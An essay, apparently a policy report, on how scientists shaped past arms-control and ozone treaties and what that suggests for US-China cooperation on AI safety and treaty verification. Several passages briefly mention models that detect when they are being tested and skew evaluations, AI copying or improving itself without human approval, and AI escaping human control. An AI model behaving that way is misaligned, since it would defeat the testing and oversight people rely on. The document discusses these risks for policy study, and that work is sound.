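The official work on monitoring had started a decade earlier. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a usable system. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) describes how their idea led the disarmament conference in Geneva to create a permanent Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. The group, in which Console was a member for Italy, included experts from NATO, the Soviet bloc and neutral countries. It was to design a network of seismic stations, a way to share their data,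 and centres to analyse the data.

The Group tested its design in three worldwide trials:

| Trial | What the stations shared | Who analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Short summaries of each signal, mostly over weather services' telex lines | Experimental international centres |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, over faster links | Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
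| 1995–2000 | Continuous data from stations in more than 50 countries | One prototype centre in Arlington |

Formal negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994. The mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required negotiators to take the Group's work into account. They could easily do so because many of the experts were also in Geneva. Members of the Group later joined the staff of the treaty's organisation in Vienna or represented their governments there. Frode Ringdal of Norway, for example, was the Group's scientific secretary throughout its twenty years, and then led tasks in the organisation's working group on verification until 2016.

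The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities, and the treaty's organisation had certified 303 of them by late 2021, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

Ringdal and his co-authors, who have good reason to value the Group's work, still say that the negotiators exploited "a window of political opportunity". The Cold War was over, the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in 1990, and the United States had stopped in 1992. France and China finished their final series of tests in 1996, just before the treaty opened for signature. The Group had existed for almost eighteen years when negotiations began in 1994, so it can hardly explain their timing, though it helps to explain how governments could agree on a worldwide monitoring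 system in under three years.

Good verification did not bring the treaty into force. India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva in August 1996, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But 44 named states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents said that very small tests might escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons. Seismologists could answer only the first argument. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in June 2026 the CTBTO Youth Group (2026) still described the treaty's entry into force as a future event.

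### Missile defence

Pugwash and similar meetings may have had their greatest effect on missile defence. Von Hippel (1989) recounts in *Arms Control Physics* that American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues in 1964 that defensive missiles would not work against a determined adversary. The wider argument was that a defence would also speed up the arms race, because the other side could add warheads more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors. Both sides would end up with more weapons and be no safer.

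Soviet leaders did not accept this at first. When Lyndon Johnson proposed limits on missile defence in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, answered that defensive weapons save lives. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, concludes that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. The community consisted of several factions that disagreed about a good deal but had common rivals. Adler stresses that politicians selected only some of its ideas. Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines scientists' international contacts from the Soviet side. He argues that the closed Soviet system made it hard for foreign scientists and their Soviet allies to reach the leadership,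 but that once they did, the few leaders they persuaded could change policy quickly.

A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union feared losing a race in missile defence. In September 1967 the United States announced plans to build its own system, with better technology than the Soviet one around Moscow. The Soviet government agreed to talks the following summer. The American government had doubts too, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the system.

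The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. Soviet scientists had heard the argument three years before Kosygin rejected it, so the argument alone was not enough to change Soviet policy. The American programme then gave Soviet leaders a reason to reconsider, and they had advisers who could explain why a mutual limit made sense.

Opposition to missile defence lasted longer in Moscow than in Washington. After Reagan proposed a new missile defence in 1983, a group of Soviet scientists asked American colleagues whether they had changed their minds about it. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty "strengthened rather than weakened", in a letter quoted by Physics Today. This exchange led to visits, and the seismic project grew out of them. The United States left the treaty in 2002, although most of the scientific arguments against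 missile defence had not changed.

### The ozone layer

Ozone depletion is the best-known case of scientists defining a problem that nobody had noticed before. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Sunlight would break the CFCs apart and free chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom would take oxygen from an ozone molecule, lose it in a second reaction, and then react with another ozone molecule, so it could destroy many thousands of them.

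The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments agreed on a framework convention that contained no limits, and two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. About 150 scientists then completed an international assessment, which gave negotiators a common set of estimates. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The parties agreed in 1990 to phase them out.

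Scientists had not yet proved what caused the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Research aircraft were still taking the decisive measurements that month, and a panel of scientists announced a firm link to CFCs only in March 1988. Governments therefore accepted the first limits based on theory and models, then tightened them as the evidence improved. The protocol required regular scientific assessments, which made it easier to tighten the limits and kept experts in an official role after the negotiations ended.

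Commercial interests explain part of the result. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It faced the prospect of stricter rules at home, wanted its competitors to face them too, and was well placed to sell substitutes. Britain and France had the same scientific evidence but resisted deep cuts for longer, partly to protect their own producers. Haas acknowledges that states often react differently to the same expert consensus, but he found that atmospheric scientists employed by industry stood by their conclusions even when these conflicted with their company's immediate interests. He would expect this of an epistemic community, and it made the findings harder for the companies to dismiss.

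Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) gives more credit to officials who could translate the science into arguments for action than to the scientists, because many of the scientists avoided recommending policies. On her account, somebody inside government has to make use of a scientific consensus for it to affect policy.

### Biological weapons

Scientists also campaigned against biological weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson urged the Nixon administration to give them up, and Nixon renounced them in November 1969. During the 1960s a Pugwash study group had tried out inspections at laboratories in several European countries, but the 1972 convention did not provide for them. Governments found the convention easy to accept because both superpowers had nuclear weapons and their generals doubted that they could control a disease on a battlefield.

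Leading Soviet scientists helped start the secret programme that broke the convention. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. He did so partly because military money would help Soviet biology catch up. Western scientists relied on the same Academy for contacts with their Soviet colleagues.

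Those contacts sometimes spread false information. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. In 1988, at Meselson's invitation, Soviet doctors presented this explanation on a tour of the United States, and he found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city that mapped where the victims had been and showed that these places lay in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Scientists established the truth only once they could work independently on the spot. Western governments had learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989.

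Governments later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. An expert group studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that a combination of them could be useful. Negotiations began in 1995 and ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The biologists had a harder task than the seismologists who worked on detecting nuclear tests, because a small laboratory can make either a vaccine or a weapon and gives off no signal that a distant instrument could record.

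### Did the scientists make the difference?

According to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), most research on epistemic communities examines single cases and focuses narrowly on groups of scientists. This makes it easy to exaggerate the scientists' influence. Suppose experts organised around 40 international problems and governments signed treaties on ten of them. A researcher who studied only the ten treaties would find that experts were involved in every one, and would miss the 30 groups that worked on problems that led to no treaty. Historians have written far more about the Montreal Protocol than about the experts who studied biological verification in the 1990s.

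Haas suggests that a better method is to compare countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, compare policy before and after the community got involved, and ask what else could have produced the same decisions. He notes that earlier studies found scientists had at best a slight and temporary influence on American policy. He also concedes that the distribution of power strongly affects whether governments follow expert advice.

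The main rival explanation is that governments listen to experts when their interests have already changed. Leaders may consult them to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. The test ban fits this explanation well. Seismologists had adequate methods by about 1970, but the treaty came about 25 years later, when the nuclear powers had less need to test.

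But changed interests do not explain what a treaty contains. After the nuclear powers lost interest in testing, negotiators still needed to know where to put seismic stations and how to distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. In 1994 they had a monitoring system that experts had already tried out twice. Negotiators of the 1972 biological weapons treaty had nothing comparable, and they left verification out. The comparison is imperfect, because biological weapons are harder to monitor and the Soviet Union might have refused inspections anyway, but it suggests that preparation matters most when a political opportunity is short.

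### What AI has in common with these cases

In the three more successful cases, scientists had something to measure. In all four cases, governments had alternatives to any technology they gave up.

| Case | What outsiders could measure | What governments could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Seismic waves | Weapon designs they had already tested |
| Missile defence | Launchers and radars, visible to satellites | Offensive missiles |
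| Ozone | Production and trade of CFCs | Substitute chemicals |
| Biological weapons | Very little | Nuclear weapons |
| Frontier AI | Chips and electricity, but not capability | Existing models |

AI lies between nuclear tests and biological weapons on the first measure and looks worse than any of the four on the second. Existing models are useful, but they will not seem an adequate substitute to a government that expects the next generation to decide wars or transform its economy.

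The seismologists' task also became easier over time. An explosion of a given size produces much the same waves whenever it takes place, so every improvement in instruments made cheating harder. AI inspectors face the opposite trend, because better algorithms allow the same work to be done at smaller sites, which are harder to find. In this respect AI is more like biology, where advances have made it easier to do dangerous work in a small laboratory.

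AI researchers are also less united than the ozone scientists were by the late 1980s. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, AI researchers disagreed about how likely a disaster is. In Haas's terms, many of them share methods but not beliefs about what causes the danger. They may agree more easily on narrower questions, such as whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen. Many of the best-informed researchers also work for the companies a treaty would restrict. The ozone case is mildly encouraging here, though CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while AI is almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

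Governments could copy the Group of Scientific Experts fairly directly for AI. The Group had an official mandate, terms long enough to plan several years of trials, and national laboratories that paid for much of the work. Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar body to study how to verify nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. They say its work would not replace disarmament or be a precondition for it. An AI group set up on that basis could start work before either the United States or China had accepted any limit.

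A similar group for AI would need something safe to practise on. The Group ran its trials mainly on natural earthquakes, so American and Soviet scientists could build a system for detecting nuclear tests without revealing anything about their own. AI has no natural equivalent, but engineers from rival countries could train a small, freely available model on a few dozen chips. One side could hide a second training run among the permitted work, and the other could try to detect it with its instruments.

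## What scientific cooperation on AI has achieved and what limits it

American and Chinese engineers have not yet announced a joint trial of this kind. When scientists from the two countries work together on AI safety, they mostly produce warnings, lists of research priorities and reviews of the evidence. These have given governments a fairly consistent account of the dangers, but policies that changed because of them are much harder to find.

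### Warnings from senior scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent researchers from China and the West. The scientists meet for a few days and publish a statement in their own names, so no government has to approve it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research group FAR.AI. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. IDAIS lists four meetings up to July 2025.

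| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, such as a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments should prepare for AI emergencies and fund independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and states should agree on verifiable red lines |

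The first demand has had little visible effect, since no leading developer has announced that it spends a third of its research budget on safety. The red lines have gained wider support. Eighteen months after the Beijing meeting, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments for similar bans, and Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed that too. But states have not adopted any of these bans.

Supporters compare the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits with influencing several arms treaties. Noema is not a neutral source, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped to organise the Venice meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Some participants have access to leaders. For example, Xi Jinping wrote Yao a letter in June 2024 praising his work. But such access does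 not guarantee influence, and Xi's letter did not endorse any red line.

### A shared research agenda

Singapore's government convenes a broader group, which includes companies and officials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors broadly agreed on after a conference in May 2026, which followed a similar one in April 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part, as did Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The list of contributors includes researchers from a think tank under China's industry ministry but nobody from an American government agency. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest models, are also absent from the list.

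The writers began with proposals from an existing review of AI safety research, sent a draft to all the participants, and revised it over several rounds. The 2025 edition covered how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. The new edition adds "societal resilience", meaning ways to limit the damage when prevention fails. One reason is that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

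Two of the priorities matter particularly for a treaty: designing tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and developing hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing their secrets. Employees of rival companies in rival countries have therefore put verification on the same research agenda, a modest but real achievement that did not require any of them to accept a limit.

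Casper and Mindermann hope the agenda will guide research funding, but they recognise that a lack of research is only part of the problem. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

### Two reviews of the evidence

The Singapore group used the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that the British government launched after the Bletchley summit. The stated purpose of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) was a "shared, science-based, up-to-date understanding" of the subject. More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, wrote the latest edition (Bengio, 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. The report does not endorse any policy.

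*Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026) reports that the United States took part in the earlier editions but declined to back this one. American scientists can still contribute, but their government is freer to ignore the result.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal status, because the General Assembly created it and appointed its 40 members. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Secretary-General chose the candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any country. Two members are American, two are Chinese and one is Russian. The panel may study only non-military AI, so it cannot examine autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

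The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, released on 1 July 2026, warns that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. This would be a serious handicap in treaty talks, because those countries would have to rely on what American and Chinese experts told them.

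The members wrote the report in about a month and a half. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said differences between nations were not the hardest part, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

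At the same briefing, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila could use the report because it did not tell them what to do.

That is probably a sensible choice for a body that needs both American and Chinese members. But unlike the seismologists who worked on the nuclear test ban, the panel therefore gives negotiators a description of the problem and no design for a solution. It could at least review what scientists know about verifying limits on AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, the shorter briefs it has planned instead cover the environment, child safety and whether existing governance works.

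### The vote on the panel and the argument about its independence

The General Assembly set up the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing its members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

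The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. China voted yes and asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

The most detailed criticism came a week after the report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that readers cannot tell how the panel protects itself from companies and governments:

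- The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions.
- It contains no declarations of the members' interests. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reports that one member is a senior director at Google DeepMind and another works at a Microsoft research laboratory.
- It warns that developers test their own models, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.
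- It presents a broad consensus, although the panel's mandate is to record disagreements as well.

Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

The UN does not appear to have answered them directly, though its FAQ, which predates the article, addresses some of the same concerns. Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The UN does not review or approve their findings, which is a fair answer to the worry that UN officials might edit the science. But the FAQ does not commit the UN to publishing the disclosures, so outsiders have to trust that somebody is checking them. This gap dates from the panel's founding. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules and settled for a vague resolution,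 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

The complaint about hidden disagreement is the most important one for a treaty. Ressa's description of how members negotiated the text supports it, since readers see the findings that survived but not the ones members fought over. If half the panel thought AI might escape human control within three years and half thought it never would, treaty negotiators would need to know that. Researchers at Fudan University view the report more favourably and say its real value is that members agreed on so much so quickly.

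In climate science, governments approve the main summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report line by line. Tucker and colleagues see this as a threat to independence, and it can weaken the wording. But a government that has approved a finding will struggle to dispute it later in negotiations. Without such approval, the AI panel has more freedom in what it writes, but governments can disregard its findings more easily.

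### Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University hold the longest-running of the main track two dialogues on AI. Its main public product is a glossary of AI terms. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere also met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. The talks reportedly produced proposals that fed into discussions around a UN Security Council meeting on AI and the Bletchley summit. Nobody has published the proposals, so outsiders can't compare them with what governments later said.

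Karman Lucero makes the broader claim, in an essay for Project Syndicate, that the main conclusions of unofficial talks "usually inform policymaking processes in both countries", and that such talks are often necessary before governments can agree. His example of success is cooperation against fentanyl, where Biden and Xi reached a political agreement first, and unofficial talks and police cooperation then helped to carry it out. This example is better evidence that experts can make an agreement work than that they can bring one about.

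The table separates influence that outsiders can check from influence that someone has only claimed or that the timing suggests.

| Expert work | What happened next | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body proposes a scientific panel, 2024 | General Assembly creates one, 2025 | Documented, since the UN says the panel builds on the proposal |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Singapore research agenda | Documented, but only among scientists |
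| IDAIS red lines, 2024 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Similar demands and some of the same signatories |
| Both reviews of the evidence | Diplomatic meetings discuss similar risks | Reported by anonymous experts |
| Geneva talks with companies, 2023 | Security Council meeting and Bletchley summit | Claimed |
| Brookings–Tsinghua glossary | US-China texts of September 2026 | None visible, since the two governments used different names for the technology |

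The best-documented case produced another scientific body rather than a rule. The reported convergence on risks is encouraging, and Tanner and colleagues found that experts at a July 2026 meeting partly credited the two reviews for it. But Bengio chairs one review and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

### Did experts bring about the 2024 nuclear statement?

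The statement by Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is a good test of expert influence, because specialists had discussed the danger for years. The public record shows this sequence:

1. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official American body under Eric Schmidt, published its *Final Report*. It recommended that the United States declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the promise in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and similar promises from Russia and China.
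2. In 2022 the United States made the commitment together with France and the United Kingdom. The Nuclear Posture Review that October promised to keep a human "in the loop".
3. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, Reuters reported.
4. Six months later, Biden and Xi issued their statement in Lima.

The step from 2021 to 2022 is strong evidence of expert influence, because the commission named the document in which the promise should appear, and the promise then appeared there. But these experts were advising their own government through an official channel. By the time the subject reached Xi, the United States had held its position for two years and mainly needed China to agree.

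Unofficial US-China talks took place throughout this period and may have helped Chinese officials understand what the statement's wording would commit them to, but the public record doesn't show whether they did. A Chinese academic account, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), treats the statement as an agreement between the presidents and doesn't credit unofficial talks, although academics would have had good reason to mention their colleagues' part. Expert discussion clearly came before the statement, but the evidence that it shaped the result concerns only the American side.

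Experts have sometimes overstated what the statement covers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes it as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the published sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Which research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues mainly examine what the United States and China could work on together without helping each other too much. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental explosion would have endangered both countries, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

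For each area of research, they consider four risks. Cooperation could advance the most powerful AI in general, or help the rival's AI more than one's own. It could also expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
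|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is well suited to scientific cooperation because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, and confirming that number doesn't improve the model. The main danger is that one side hides a flaw in the shared tools and later uses it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

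Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents or setting risk thresholds. They carry little risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. But governments can still use them to gain an advantage, because a country benefits when others have to adopt a standard its own companies already follow.

Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, is riskier because people could also use it to build dangerous systems. Evaluations are difficult because testers try to draw out a model's full ability to find the worst it can do, and the same techniques can improve the model. For example, asking early language models to "think step by step" made them better at many tasks.

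These ratings are expert judgements, and all 22 researchers involved worked at Western institutions. A Chinese team might be more worried about verification equipment that American engineers had designed. Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits of each area for later work, so two governments following the ratings could choose the safest subjects and learn very little. Verification looks like the best choice because its risk is fairly low and it has an obvious use in a treaty.

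### A joint programme that could start now

A small programme could combine a verification trial, a shared definition of an AI incident, and common methods for testing models.

In the verification trial, one team would look for training runs that the other had hidden. The trial could take place in Singapore, on chips that both countries' export rules allow the teams to use. With sensors outside the chips, no one would have to reveal chip designs. The two teams would publish the number of hidden runs they caught, the number of false alarms, and any secrets the sensors exposed. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, is a precedent.

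The definition of an incident is more urgent, because the American and Chinese governments have agreed on an alert channel without saying publicly what should trigger an alert. Bucknall and colleagues say that a reporting standard has to specify how serious an incident must be, what information to share and who should receive it. Experts could test a draft on past cases. Suppose an American team and a Chinese team separately read 50 incidents and each decides that 20% deserve an alert. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 68% of the cases:

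0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

Agreement on 35 of the 50 would therefore be barely better than chance, and the definition would need more work. Agreement on 47 would suggest that officials could use it. The cases on which the teams disagreed would show which words in the definition caused the disagreement.

To develop common testing methods, both teams could work on the same freely available model. They could start with its reliability or its performance in different languages, where there is little to hide. A good next subject would be how to tell when a model has recognised that it is being tested, since this makes everyone's results less trustworthy. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons should come last, if at all, because the test questions could be useful to an attacker.

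Friendly countries already do some joint testing of AI. In 2024 an international network of government AI safety institutes tried out joint tests using British and Singaporean software, but China was not a member. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the same think tank that took part in Singapore, invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and resources. Western institutes could find out how serious the offer is by proposing a small joint test.

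### Visas, research rules and export controls

Even a small programme needs people to travel, and both the United States and China restrict this. In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it linked to China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but three months later President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. A laboratory can't easily plan a two-year project around rules that change this quickly. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets.

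Research security rules can also discourage work that remains legal. American universities and funding agencies require scientists to disclose foreign ties, and between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran a programme of prosecutions called the China Initiative. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those surveyed, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The most worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, which would make these figures too high. The findings still matter for cooperation because scientists of Chinese descent are the best able to work in both English and Chinese.

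The United States and China have also narrowed their own scientific cooperation. They signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and renewed it many times, then let it lapse in August 2024. The version they signed that December lasts five years and covers only basic research. The State Department said the new agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. Universities can still cooperate, because the agreement applies only to government agencies. But an American national laboratory that wanted to run a verification trial with a Chinese institute would need separate political approval.

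China may soon restrict what its researchers can send abroad. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases and simplify licensing for other open-source technology. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

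The exemption protects finished work better than work in progress. Suppose laboratories in Shanghai and California wrote software together to detect hidden training. Anyone could share the published paper, but the Shanghai team would have been sending unpublished code abroad for months before publication. If the code fell into one of the 23 categories, the team might have to register it or apply for a licence. American export rules generally exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish as well as research they have already published. China could remove much of the problem by doing the same for safety research in its final list.

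Scientists have kept working together in spite of these rules, though cooperation seems to have stopped growing quickly. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and stayed ahead until their data end in 2022. Most American papers on AI safety, however, had no foreign co-author. Across AI as a whole, Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023* found that US-China collaborations had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but grew by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021. In January 2026, Wired reported that about 3% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors from institutions in both countries, much the same as a year earlier.

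### Company secrets and what Chinese scientists can say

Private companies control the most advanced models, so academics often need the companies' permission to study them properly. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI inside the company, which makes the supervision harder to understand even for the company's own staff. Outsiders see even less, since a visiting scientist could examine a model's answers without learning how the developer had trained it or what safeguards the developer had removed for internal use.

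The problem is worse for Chinese researchers. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership. American scientists can download and test Moonshot's best model, but a Chinese laboratory has no comparable way to check an American company's claims about its models. Joint tests on freely available models avoid this problem, though they leave out the American models that worry the Chinese government most.

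Politics also affects what Chinese participants can say. Lucero traces their caution to the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022, after which the heads of those companies lost much of their public voice. He adds that many Chinese experts see the risks of AI as distant and abstract, while American chip controls are hurting their industry now. So a Chinese scientist who brings every conversation back to chips may be following the official line or may be sincerely concerned about the controls.

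But Chinese scientists do warn about the dangers of AI. Yao signed statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and other Chinese researchers have signed warnings that people could lose control of AI. This shows that the government tolerates such warnings, but not that it would accept a limit on Chinese companies. American scientists face almost the opposite problem. They can criticise their government freely, and two of them sit on a UN panel that it voted against.
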